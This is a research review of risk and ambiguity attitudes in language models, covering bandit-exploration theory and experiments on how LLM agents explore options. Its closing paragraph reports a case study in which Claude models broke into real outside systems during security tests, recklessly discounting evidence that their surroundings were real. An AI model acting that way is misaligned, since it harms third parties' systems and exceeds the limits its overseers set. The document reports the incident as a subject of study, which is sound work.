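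*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found more consistency across tasks. Six models navigated a drone, prioritised patients and allocated investments. In each task, they first rated how risky the situation was and then chose how cautiously to act. Comparing the two answers helps separate models that rate the risk as low from models that rate it as high but accept it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks.

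Grok 4 did not fit the pattern. It was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the other rankings, and the agreement was not statistically significant. The result therefore depends heavily on leaving out one of six models after seeing how it behaved. The three tasks also shared a structure, which made them an easier test of consistency than comparing choices in lotteries with personal advice.

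### Do models act on their own probabilities?

An agent doing a real task is rarely told the odds, so it has to estimate its own chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models act on these estimates. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code.

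The models' choices closely followed their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted most decisions. But the models' estimates were too high. The models could complete only half of the contracts on average, yet kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures.

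The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt asked for the probability and the decision in a single reply, so a model may have accepted partly because that was consistent with the "90%" it had just written. Barkan and colleagues also chose the cut-offs to fit the decisions as well as possible, so a model that accepted nearly every contract would fit a low cut-off whatever probabilities it stated. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation would be a stricter test.

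The models' reluctance to accept contracts could also reflect ambiguity aversion. A risk-neutral agent that trusts its estimates should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues interpret the reluctance as risk aversion, but the chance of success was the model's own uncertain estimate, not a known probability. A model that declined a contract at 65% might be averse to the risk of losing a dollar, or it might not trust its estimate. The prompt also told models to decline contracts when they weren't confident of success, which could produce the same reluctance.

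Adding a lottery with stated odds would help separate these explanations. Suppose a model accepts a gamble to win or lose $1 when the stated chance of winning is at least 55%, but accepts coding contracts with the same payoffs only when it estimates its chance of success to be at least 70%. Risk aversion can explain the first five points above 50%, since it applies equally to both gambles. The other 15 points would reflect distrust of its own estimate, which could be ambiguity aversion or a sensible correction for overconfidence. Comparing the model's estimates with its actual success rate would show how much correction it needs.

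### Which claims about ambiguity survive?

Bini and colleagues' four main models weren't simply expecting one colour to be rare, and GPT-4's answers to the three-colour urn didn't come from a habit of picking the first option. These findings hold for those models and prompts. But if a model estimates the unknown odds evenhandedly, the two bets in each of those questions are equally good, so none of the models had to give up any expected winnings to avoid ambiguity. GPT-4 also wasn't ambiguity averse in general, because it switched to the unknown odds in the fruit problem.

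The risk studies did not measure matching probabilities for urns with unknown contents, but they suggest what this better test might find in newer models. A model that maximises its average payoff needs a probability to calculate that average. If it treats red and black as equally likely, its matching probability will be close to 0.50 for each colour, even if it always chooses the known urn at even odds. Claude Opus 5 seems more likely to depart from 0.50, since it gives less weight to average payoffs than the other leading models do.

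The size of the discount matters for an agent that has to try new methods. If its familiar method works half the time and it prefers known odds only to break ties, it will switch to an untried method that it thinks has a 51% chance of working. If it instead marks down unknown odds by eight percentage points, it will stay with the familiar method until its estimate for the new one passes 58%.

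## What does ambiguity aversion do to exploration in theory?

An agent that values an option less because its odds are unknown loses, at most, some average payoff in a single choice. It can lose much more if the same choice keeps coming up, because trying an unfamiliar option also shows whether it is worth using again. The value of information is the extra payoff an agent can expect later from acting on what it learns from a trial. How much of this value an ambiguity-averse agent gives up depends on how wide a range of odds it considers possible and how many choices it has left.

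Researchers usually study this with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and sees only the result of the option it chose. Its regret is the average payoff it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

### Optimism and pessimism as rules for exploring

The standard advice for bandit problems is to be optimistic about the unknown. The agent ranks each option *a* by an upper confidence bound, a figure that the option's true average probably doesn't exceed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

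UCB(*a*) = *r*(*a*) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*N*(*a*))).

Here *r*(*a*) is the option's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and δ is the chance of error the agent tolerates. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. A pessimistic agent uses a lower confidence bound, which subtracts the same amount:

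LCB(*a*) = *r*(*a*) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*N*(*a*))).

With δ = 0.05, the two rules disagree about the following options:

| Option | Record | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 55 wins in 100 tries | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar | 8 wins in 16 tries | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The optimistic agent picks the unfamiliar option. If that option keeps winning half the time, its upper bound drops below 0.67 after about 50 tries in total, and the agent goes back to the familiar one. The pessimistic agent picks the familiar option, so it gets no new results for the unfamiliar one, whose lower bound stays at 0.19. It will switch only if the familiar option's lower bound falls below 0.19, even if the unfamiliar option actually wins 80% of the time.

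*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves that an optimistic rule can keep expected regret growing only with the logarithm of *n*, the total number of choices so far. The rule gives option *j* a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ), where *n*ⱼ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. The bonus of a neglected option slowly grows, so the agent eventually tries it again. If one option wins 80% of the time and another wins 50%, the paper's bound on the expected loss over 100,000 choices is about 308 wins. An agent that never tries the better option loses 30,000 on average.

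An agent that ranks options by their best plausible value looks ambiguity seeking, but its optimism is only a way to collect information, and other ways can also work. In Auer and colleagues' experiments, a rule that picks an option at random less and less often over time almost always did best when it was well tuned, but its performance dropped quickly when it wasn't.

### One bandit worked through

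Suppose an agent has *T* rounds and two options. The known option wins with probability 0.5. The unknown option wins with probability 0.8 in the good case and 0.2 in the bad case, and the agent doesn't know which case it is in. It considers trying the unknown option once, then keeping it for all later rounds if it wins and switching to the known option if it loses.

- **In the good case**, the trial wins 0.8 times on average. The agent then keeps the option with a chance of 0.8 and drops it with a chance of 0.2, so each later round wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 times on average.
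- **In the bad case**, the trial wins 0.2 times on average, and each later round wins 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 times.

If the agent thinks the two cases equally likely, the plan yields an expected 0.5 + 0.59(*T* − 1) wins, compared with 0.5*T* for never trying. The trial loses no wins on average, and its information adds 0.09 wins to every later round, so trying is better whenever at least two rounds remain. Knowing for certain which case applied would add 0.15 wins per round, so a single trial provides more than half of the possible gain.

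An agent that plans for the worse of the two cases values the plan at 0.2 + 0.44(*T* − 1). This is below 0.5*T* for every *T*, so the agent never tries. A less extreme agent might put the probability of the good case between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst prior in that range is 0.3, which makes the plan worth 0.38 + 0.53(*T* − 1). The agent gives up 0.12 expected wins on the trial and gains 0.03 in each later round, so it tries only if more than five rounds remain, counting the trial.

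| Lowest probability of the good case | Value of the plan | Fewest rounds at which the agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.59(*T* − 1) | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 + 0.56(*T* − 1) | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 + 0.53(*T* − 1) | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 + 0.515(*T* − 1) | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 + 0.5(*T* − 1) | never |
| 0 | 0.2 + 0.44(*T* − 1) | never |

The agents in the last two rows refuse for different reasons. Under the simple plan, a lucky win in the bad case commits the agent to a poor option for the rest of the game. A more patient plan keeps the unknown option until its losses outnumber its wins. In the bad case, the agent then loses only half a win on average, however long the game. In the good case, it has a 75% chance of never dropping the option, and it gains an average of 0.3 wins in every round it stays. With this plan, even an agent whose lowest probability is 0.1 would try the option if it had about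 20 rounds. But an agent whose lowest probability is zero still expects to lose half a win, so it would refuse no matter how many rounds it had.

### Delay or a permanent stop

The breadth of the set of priors and the length of the horizon together determine whether ambiguity aversion delays learning or stops it for good. Within one game, the number of remaining rounds only falls, so an agent that won't try an unknown option now because the horizon is too short won't try it later either. If it meets the same option in a series of separate jobs, it may wait for a long enough job before trying it. Assuming it plans each job separately, the agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 would refuse the option in every five-round job and try it in the first six-round one. If no job is long enough, it never gathers the evidence that would correct its doubts.

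Evidence from elsewhere can also end the delay. In this bandit, each win multiplies the odds of the good case by four. If an agent's lowest probability for the good case is 0.1, watching someone else win twice with the unknown option raises it to 0.64, and the agent will choose that option even for a single round. If the lowest probability is zero, it stays at zero however many wins the agent sees, and the agent keeps planning for the bad case unless it also discards priors that have predicted badly.

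*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes learning as reducing ambiguity to risk. As observations accumulate, the agent's updated priors grow more alike, until picking the worst one makes no difference. The worked bandit example shows that this happens only if the agent gets observations and none of its priors rules out the truth from the start.

Ignoring evidence can be sensible if past results don't predict future ones. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a worst-case agent for a bandit whose odds are set afresh each round by an unknown process. One option's chance of winning lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always takes the second, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance, and would not switch even if the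 first kept winning more often. They defend this because an adversary could make the first option look attractive and then lower its odds when the agent chose it. If the odds were stable, the same behaviour would discard useful evidence.

Their other experiment measures how much reward an agent loses through this kind of caution. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the 70% option occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The worst-case agent acted without a probability that its world was risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that had the right probabilities. An agent that chose the worse option 99 times would have a regret of 39.6.

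When 99% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that assumed the correct percentage had the same median regret, while one that assumed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median of 609.6. In these tests, the worst-case agent did better than a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's probabilities were badly wrong.

### What economists have found

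Economists often measure the appeal of an option in a bandit problem by its Gittins index. This is the known payoff per round that an agent would value as much as the chance to try the option and drop it later. An agent is reluctant to explore an option with a low index.

Anderson (2012) showed that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes but will pay more than neutral agents to learn an option's true average. They seem to undervalue information they have to find by experimenting and overvalue information that someone gives them. Ten rounds of the worked bandit, with the simple plan as the only way to explore, produce the same pattern:

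| Agent's range for the probability of the good case | Highest known chance of winning at which it still tries | Wins it would pay to learn which case applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exactly | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The moderately averse agent is less willing than the neutral one to try the unknown option, but it pays more to be told the answer. Being told removes the ambiguity before it acts, while experimenting requires an ambiguous bet. The agent with the widest range, however, pays nothing, because it plans for the bad case, in which the answer would only confirm its choice of the known option.

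In a laboratory test with six two-option bandits, Anderson found indexes significantly below the optimal values and willingness to pay significantly above them. The work began as Anderson's 2001 dissertation, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, which also tested other explanations. People experimented too little even when searching cost nothing and risk was held constant, and neither impatience nor risk aversion could explain the results. Ambiguity aversion predicts that their errors would also change with small changes in the mean and variance of payoffs, but the errors changed only with the length of the game. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion was a likely cause, along with mental shortcuts for a hard planning problem.

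In *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, Li (2019) proved that an agent's incentive to try an option falls with the ambiguity of that option and rises with the ambiguity of the others. If the familiar method also has uncertain odds, an ambiguity-averse agent has less reason to stay with it. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people experiment too little with new technologies and consumer products.

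Li also showed that a version of the Gittins index still identifies the best choice when the agent has several priors. This index is at most the lowest index that any single prior in the set would give. It can be strictly lower because the agent must choose one plan for all the priors instead of tailoring its plan to one. In the worked bandit example, the same prior is worst for every sensible plan, so the index equals the lowest single-prior index.

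This result depends on how the model represents ambiguity. *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems* assumes an adversary who can alter the payoff distributions to minimise the agent's total profit. The adversary's best response links the options, so the agent can no longer calculate a separate index for each one and choose the option with the highest.

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) examines ambiguity about the noise in an option's results. In a short example, an agent chooses between a safe project that returns 1 and a new project that returns either 0 (bad) or 2 (good), plus noise. The agent doesn't know whether the noise averages −0.5 or +0.5, so it plans for −0.5. In the last period, it invests in the new project only if it is more than 75% sure that the project is good. If the noise averaged zero, the threshold would be 50%.

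In the full model, a more ambiguity-averse agent needs more confidence before it explores. The agent in effect subtracts a fixed penalty from the new project's return. Experience doesn't reduce this penalty, because past results don't establish how the noise will behave in future. If the penalty is larger than the project's advantage, the agent will turn the project down even if it is certain the project is better.

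Pourbabaee also adds an expert who supplies unambiguous information about the new project. This discourages exploration by further raising the confidence the agent needs to choose the new project, since the agent no longer has to learn only from its own trials. The expert is most valuable when the agent would otherwise choose the new project on fairly weak evidence.

### Exploration in continuous time

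In the bandits above, an agent either tries an option or doesn't. A robot adjusting its steering can instead explore a little or a lot by varying its actions around the one it thinks best. Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study an ambiguity-averse agent of this kind. It knows only that the variance of the noise in its environment lies between a lower and an upper bound, and its objective includes a reward for acting randomly. When the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, the best policy draws actions from a bell curve with variance

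λ / (*K* − *D*² × *s*² × *v*″).

The weight on randomness is λ, *K* reflects the cost of large actions, and *D* is how strongly actions amplify the noise. The curvature of the value function, *v*″, describes how the agent's expected future reward bends as its situation changes. The noise variance *s*² is whichever bound is worse for the agent:

- **Where the value function is concave** (*v*″ is negative), noise hurts, so the agent assumes the upper bound. With λ, *K* and *D* all equal to 1 and *v*″ = −1, raising that bound from 1 to 3 halves the variance of its actions from 0.5 to 0.25.
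- **Where the value function is convex** (*v*″ is positive), noise helps, so the agent assumes the lower bound. With *v*″ = 0.5, raising that bound from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the variance of its actions from 1.25 to 1.67.

Raising the upper bound, which increases Knightian uncertainty, therefore reduces exploration when the value function is concave but has no direct effect when it is convex. In the convex case, raising the lower bound narrows the range of possible noise and increases exploration. If both bounds rise together, exploration falls in the concave case and grows in the convex one. These comparisons hold the curvature fixed, although it can depend on the bounds. Li and colleagues derive a complete solution only for a concave value function, so the convex result has less support.

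In this solution, exploring reduces an agent's payoff by λ/(2ρ), where ρ is its discount rate. This amount doesn't depend on the noise bounds. Ambiguity aversion also never stops exploration here, because the objective rewards randomness directly. In the worked bandit, by contrast, information was the only reason to explore, so an agent that distrusted the odds enough could stop exploring.

### When pessimism is the right rule

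An optimistic agent can correct a mistaken estimate of an option by trying it. It can't do this in offline learning, where it has only a fixed record of past data and no further interaction with the environment (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An agent that has to pick a method from last year's logs, for a job that will run once, is in much the same position. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive in offline learning because it leads the agent to choose confidently among actions for which it has little data.

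Even choosing the option with the highest recorded average is dangerous. Suppose one option won 600 of its 1,000 tries, and 50 others were each tried once and really win only 30% of the time. At least one of the 50 almost certainly won its only try, giving it a perfect average. An agent that picks the highest average will choose one of these and win half as often as it could have. With δ = 0.05, the lower confidence bound is 0.56 for the well-tested option and below zero for any option tried once, so a pessimistic agent, which picks the highest lower bound, chooses the well-tested option.

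The pessimistic rule also demands less of the record. To rely on plain averages, an agent needs enough data on every option. With lower bounds, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, it can compete with any policy that the data cover well, however thin the rest of the record. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a limit on the expected shortfall from the best option, which is roughly proportional to

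√(*C* × ln(2*NA*) / *N*),

where *N* is the size of the record, *A* is the number of options, and 1/*C* is the smallest share of the record that the best option might have. If that share is a tenth, *C* is 10. Making the record four times as large roughly halves the limit.

The benefit of pessimism fades as the dataset grows. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compared an agent that maximised estimated value with one that first subtracted 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate. The data covered one of the actions poorly. With the smallest dataset, the pessimistic agent chose that action 23% of the time, compared with 49% for the other agent, and its policy was worth 0.053 more. With the largest dataset, both agents chose the action about 2% of the time or less, and the pessimistic agent's advantage shrank to 0.004.

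This pessimism is closely related to the maxmin rule. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several standard pessimistic methods amount to planning for the worst case over a set of models that fit the data. An agent may therefore behave as if it were ambiguity averse even though its designers only wanted to protect it from errors it couldn't correct.

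Pessimism isn't the best rule for every fixed record, either. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all optimal when judged by their worst-case regret across problems. Pessimism does better than the other two under a different criterion, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value. A pessimistic agent does well when the record contains plenty of data on the best option. If that option appears only once or twice, the agent will probably pass it over and can't tell from the record that it has done so.

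## Do language model agents avoid the unknown when they must learn by trying?

Language model agents often try too few of the options open to them, but little evidence so far ties this to a dislike of unknown odds. Most experiments show only that an agent neglected an option, and at least four causes could lead to that:

- Ambiguity aversion: the agent is aware that it knows little about an option, and values it less for that reason.
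- Greed: the agent picks whatever has the best results so far and ignores what it could learn from a trial.
- Failure to track uncertainty: the agent is willing to explore but can't work out which options it knows least about.
- Word associations: the agent expects an option to be good or bad because of its name.

These causes call for different remedies. Telling an agent how uncertain an option is could help if the agent has lost track of that uncertainty, but it might deter an ambiguity-averse agent from trying the option.

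### Pressing buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem described in words. The prompt asked the model to imagine a room with five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The model pressed a button, saw whether it paid, and chose again, usually for 100 rounds. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 often settled on a button too early. In more than 60% of runs in a longer, 500-round test, it stopped pressing the best button altogether after the early rounds.

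The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that exploring was worthwhile, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the list of past results with each button's average payout and number of presses. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the raw list back, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of a 200-round game in 12% of runs, compared with 3% with the summary. An optimistic confidence-bound rule did so in 2% of runs and a purely greedy rule in 47%. GPT-4 could have calculated the summary from the list, so part of the problem may have been keeping track of the results. But with 40 runs of each version, the difference is only about four runs.

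Greedy choices don't fully explain the failures either. In ten 100-round games with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average so far in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for the confidence-bound rule. Yet in half of those games it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. It tended to stay with one button for several rounds at a time, apparently often when another button had a better average. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a root cause but couldn't identify one, because the models' choices depended heavily on which game histories they saw.

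Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model ten buttons to choose from over 50 rounds. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds.

Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model could work out which button to press. In each round, it had to calculate an upper confidence bound for every button before choosing. It correctly identified the button with the highest bound 87% of the time. But when it got this right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) The model can't have failed to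 account for the uncertainty, because it had just calculated it. Either greed or ambiguity aversion would explain this result, since both favour a button the model has already tried over one it hasn't.

Trying few options isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons and only 50 rounds, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than the confidence-bound rule, which spends its first 20 rounds trying every button once.

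Small changes in wording can also affect how well models explore. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximise their reward, either "by pulling the arm" most likely to succeed or "by finding out which arm" that was. The models explored much better with the second wording. This suggests that they hadn't recognised the need to explore, which is a simpler explanation than a dislike of unknown odds. In another test, where the models had to find a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid, they often returned to squares they had already searched. Telling them to consult the record of visited squares only partly solved this.

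Results for small models are less clear. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B chose the best slot machine 89.2% of the time, far more often than standard bandit algorithms did, while three other small models did worse than the best of those algorithms. The 89.2% is hard to take at face value because it equals the model's total winnings divided by the 12,500 rounds it played, and the better machine in the paper's main example pays out only 65% of the time.

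### Choosing experiments in biochemistry

The most detailed evidence comes from a September 2026 study of a task closer to real work. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to choose laboratory experiments. In one of the seven datasets, the model had to find the combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature that gave a chemical reaction the highest yield. It proposed a few combinations in each of ten rounds and received their measured yields from existing data. The datasets held from 301 to about 159,000 candidates, and the model could test only 30 to 100 of them.

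Akke and colleagues compared the models with statistical methods that predict the result of each untested candidate and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no version of them clearly beat the average statistical method overall. To find out what kind of candidates each agent preferred, Akke and colleagues assumed that its chance of picking candidate *x* was proportional to

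*e*^(*V* × μ(*x*) + *U* × σ(*x*)).

Here μ is the predicted result and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. Both are measured in standard deviations and come from a single statistical model applied to every agent. An agent favours uncertain candidates if *U* is positive and avoids them if it is negative. For language models that reasoned before choosing, *U* was about −3, so they were about 20 times less likely to pick a candidate that was one standard deviation more uncertain than another with the same predicted result.

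This resembles strong ambiguity aversion, but an agent can also have a low *U* without any attitude to uncertainty. One of the comparison methods, directed evolution, takes the best candidate so far and changes one component at random. It never calculates uncertainty, yet its picks have low uncertainty because each one closely resembles something it has already tested. The language models' picks were also closer to tested candidates than those of any statistical method except directed evolution. Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness", meaning that the models choose candidates near the data points already in their prompt.

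According to a separate model, GPT-5-mini, 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring. When a model proposed exploring something, at least one of the components it named appeared in its next batch 94% of the time. But how strongly a model's reasoning favoured exploration only weakly predicted how many new components its picks covered, and didn't predict how different the picks were from tested candidates or how rare their components were.

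A model can follow its stated plan and still explore very little. It might propose testing an untried ligand, then combine it with the base, solvent, temperature and concentration from its best result so far. The new experiment differs from an old one only in the ligand, so it reveals little about the rest of the search space.

Akke and colleagues next gave the models a tool that ran the statistical methods and supplied their uncertainty estimates. This moved *U* about halfway towards the values for methods that seek out uncertainty, and models whose reasoning favoured exploration now explored more. *U* moved further when they removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool. They also disabled the tool's filters in that version, but separate tests with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 suggest that removing the list caused most of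 the change.

The tool's effect is evidence against ambiguity aversion as the main cause. An ambiguity-averse agent should avoid uncertain candidates at least as much when it can see how uncertain they are, but these models avoided them less with the tool. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models explored poorly because of their limited ability, not their preferences. However, the tool also ranked candidates, so a model could have picked from the top of the list without taking uncertainty into account. A version that showed the estimates without a ranking would be a stricter test.

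Asking for more exploration barely helped. Akke and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty, but none of their direct measures of exploration changed significantly. Changing a few words worked better for Sasso and colleagues, perhaps because it is easy to see which of five buttons are untried. With 159,000 combinations, the agent has to work out which ones would be informative.

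It isn't clear that these models would have done better by exploring more. Removing the list of results made them explore more widely but had no consistent effect on performance. With so few tests, staying near a good result can be a sensible strategy.

### When names guide the search

Most options in a real task have meaningful names, which a model may have learned to associate with success or failure. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested this with three options that gave 75, 50 and 25 points. In the version below, rewards had no random variation, so a single try revealed an option's exact value. In a farming task, for example, the helpful names were "Productive Grassland" for the best field and "Arid Desert" for the worst. The misleading condition swapped these two names, and the control condition used random characters as names.

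The table gives each model's regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The confidence-bound rule, which ignores names, scores 0.15.

| Model and task | Random characters | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, bandit with ranked names such as "Highest" | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, farming with descriptive names | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
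| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farming with descriptive names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing with descriptive names | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With misleading names, OLMo almost always chose a field that sounded fertile and gave 25 points, so it rarely discovered that the "desert" gave 75. Gemini ignored the names in the farming task but not in the clothing one. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but some of the differences are very large. OLMo also explored too little when the names were random characters, so names can't be the only cause of its failures.

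In the biochemistry study, names don't explain the general pattern. When Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry with unrelated categories such as cars, animals and trees, *U* was still about −2.8. But names did affect particular choices. In one reaction, the best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 included it in 48.5% of its picks when it wasn't given the names, but in only 5.6% when it was. The share of picks with the well-known X-Phos rose from 12.3% without names to 63.3% with them.

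GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as "unknown, high risk" and also as potentially valuable to explore, then left it out. This is the closest behaviour to ambiguity aversion in these studies. But chemists often cite X-Phos, partly because it works well in many similar reactions, so the model could have favoured it because it expected a higher yield, not because it was avoiding the uncertainty about CgMe-PPh. Qwen3.5 showed a similar preference, but the other three models did not clearly show one.

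Austin and colleagues also found that models explored far more when rewards were negative. They subtracted 100 points from every payoff, making the three options worth −25, −50 and −75. The differences between options stayed the same, so the change shouldn't affect which ones are worth trying. They suggest that models have learned to expect positive rewards and treat a negative number as a sign that something better must be available. The result also resembles the usual human pattern, in which people avoid unknown odds for moderately likely gains but often prefer them for moderately likely losses. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

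### Making agents explore more

Forcing a model to try every button once at the start was the most effective remedy that Schmied and colleagues tested. The largest Gemma model then nearly matched the confidence-bound rule, so it could use information well once it had some. Fine-tuning the smallest model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful choices, increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a one-point bonus for each untried button during training raised the share from 50% to 70%. These remedies would help both a greedy agent and an ambiguity-averse one, so their success doesn't show which tendency caused the problem.

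Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, instead used language models to carry out an established algorithm called posterior sampling. It works in a loop:

1. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is.
2. A second model draws one plausible hypothesis from the summary, such as a chance of winning for each button.
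3. A third model acts as though that hypothesis were true, and the first then updates the summary with the results.

The agent explores because a poorly known option sometimes looks very good in the hypothesis it draws. Suppose a familiar button has won 55 of 100 tries and an unfamiliar one has won one of two. If the agent started out treating all win rates as equally likely, the unfamiliar button has the higher win rate in about 43% of draws. The agent therefore tries it often, until the results narrow the range of plausible win rates.

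This agent, with GPT-4o in all three roles, did better than three other designs at Wordle and at guessing a combination lock's code, although none of its prompts told it to explore. In a five-button bandit, its draws were often not random enough, and it tended to favour the button with the most wins unless Arumugam and Griffiths raised the second model's temperature above 1.

They also tested a task in which an agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. A rival design, Reflexion, tried swimming upstream but gave up after some failures and settled for the small reward. That looks like a lack of persistence rather than a reluctance to try the unknown. The posterior-sampling agent also failed with GPT-4o, but matched the conventional algorithm when it used the stronger o1-mini. On a longer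 river, even the o1-mini version had trouble planning.

### Telling the causes apart

One way to rule out greed is to give no reward for the trials themselves. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others showed red half the time. The agent pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the unusual one, and was scored only on that answer.

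People found the right button in about 61% of games, against 68% for a perfect player, and the best language models did about as well as people. But every model chose which buttons to press less effectively than people, though several interpreted the results at least as well. Longer reasoning reduced losses from poor interpretation by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices of which button to press by only 3.0.

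Reward-seeking can't explain this, because the presses earned no rewards. Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain it either. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button most likely to be the unusual one, so an agent that stayed with a promising button would do well. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's presses hardly depended on the evidence so far, which fits a failure to track uncertainty.

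A two-button bandit task could separate all four causes. Button A has a stated chance *p* of winning. Button B has won once in two tries, and the agent knows nothing else about it. The experimenter varies *p* to find the value at which the agent switches from B to A, both when it has one choice left and when it has 20.

A neutral agent that started out treating every possible chance of winning with B as equally likely would now put that chance at 50%, and would raise it to 60% after another win. With one choice left, it switches to A when A's chance of winning, *p*, passes 50%. With 20 left, it could try B once, then stay with B after a win or move to A after a loss. It would then average 0.5 + 19 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *p*) wins, compared with 20*p* for always choosing A. The two are equal when *p* is about 59%, and a plan that tried B more times before settling would raise that figure.

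| Agent | Switching point with one choice left | With 20 choices left | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | at least 59% | none needed |
| Ambiguity averse | below 50% | lower than the neutral agent's | stays low when the prompt spells out B's uncertainty |
| Greedy | 50% | 50% | stays at 50% when the prompt spells out B's uncertainty |
| Loses track of uncertainty | 50% | about 50% | rises when the prompt spells out B's uncertainty |
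| Guided by names | depends on the names | depends on the names | moves when the names change places |

None of the studies above ran this comparison. Austin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pan, Xie and Wilson that statistically separates searching for information from random choice, repetition and word associations, but that list leaves out ambiguity aversion. Psychologists already vary the number of remaining choices in the Horizon Task, an experiment with human participants. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) analyses more than a million of its trials, in which people's choices became more variable when they had more choices left. A test of language models should therefore check whether extra switching favours the less familiar button, since an agent that merely chooses more randomly will also switch more.

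### Rash actions in unfamiliar settings

An agent can explore narrowly and still be careless. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

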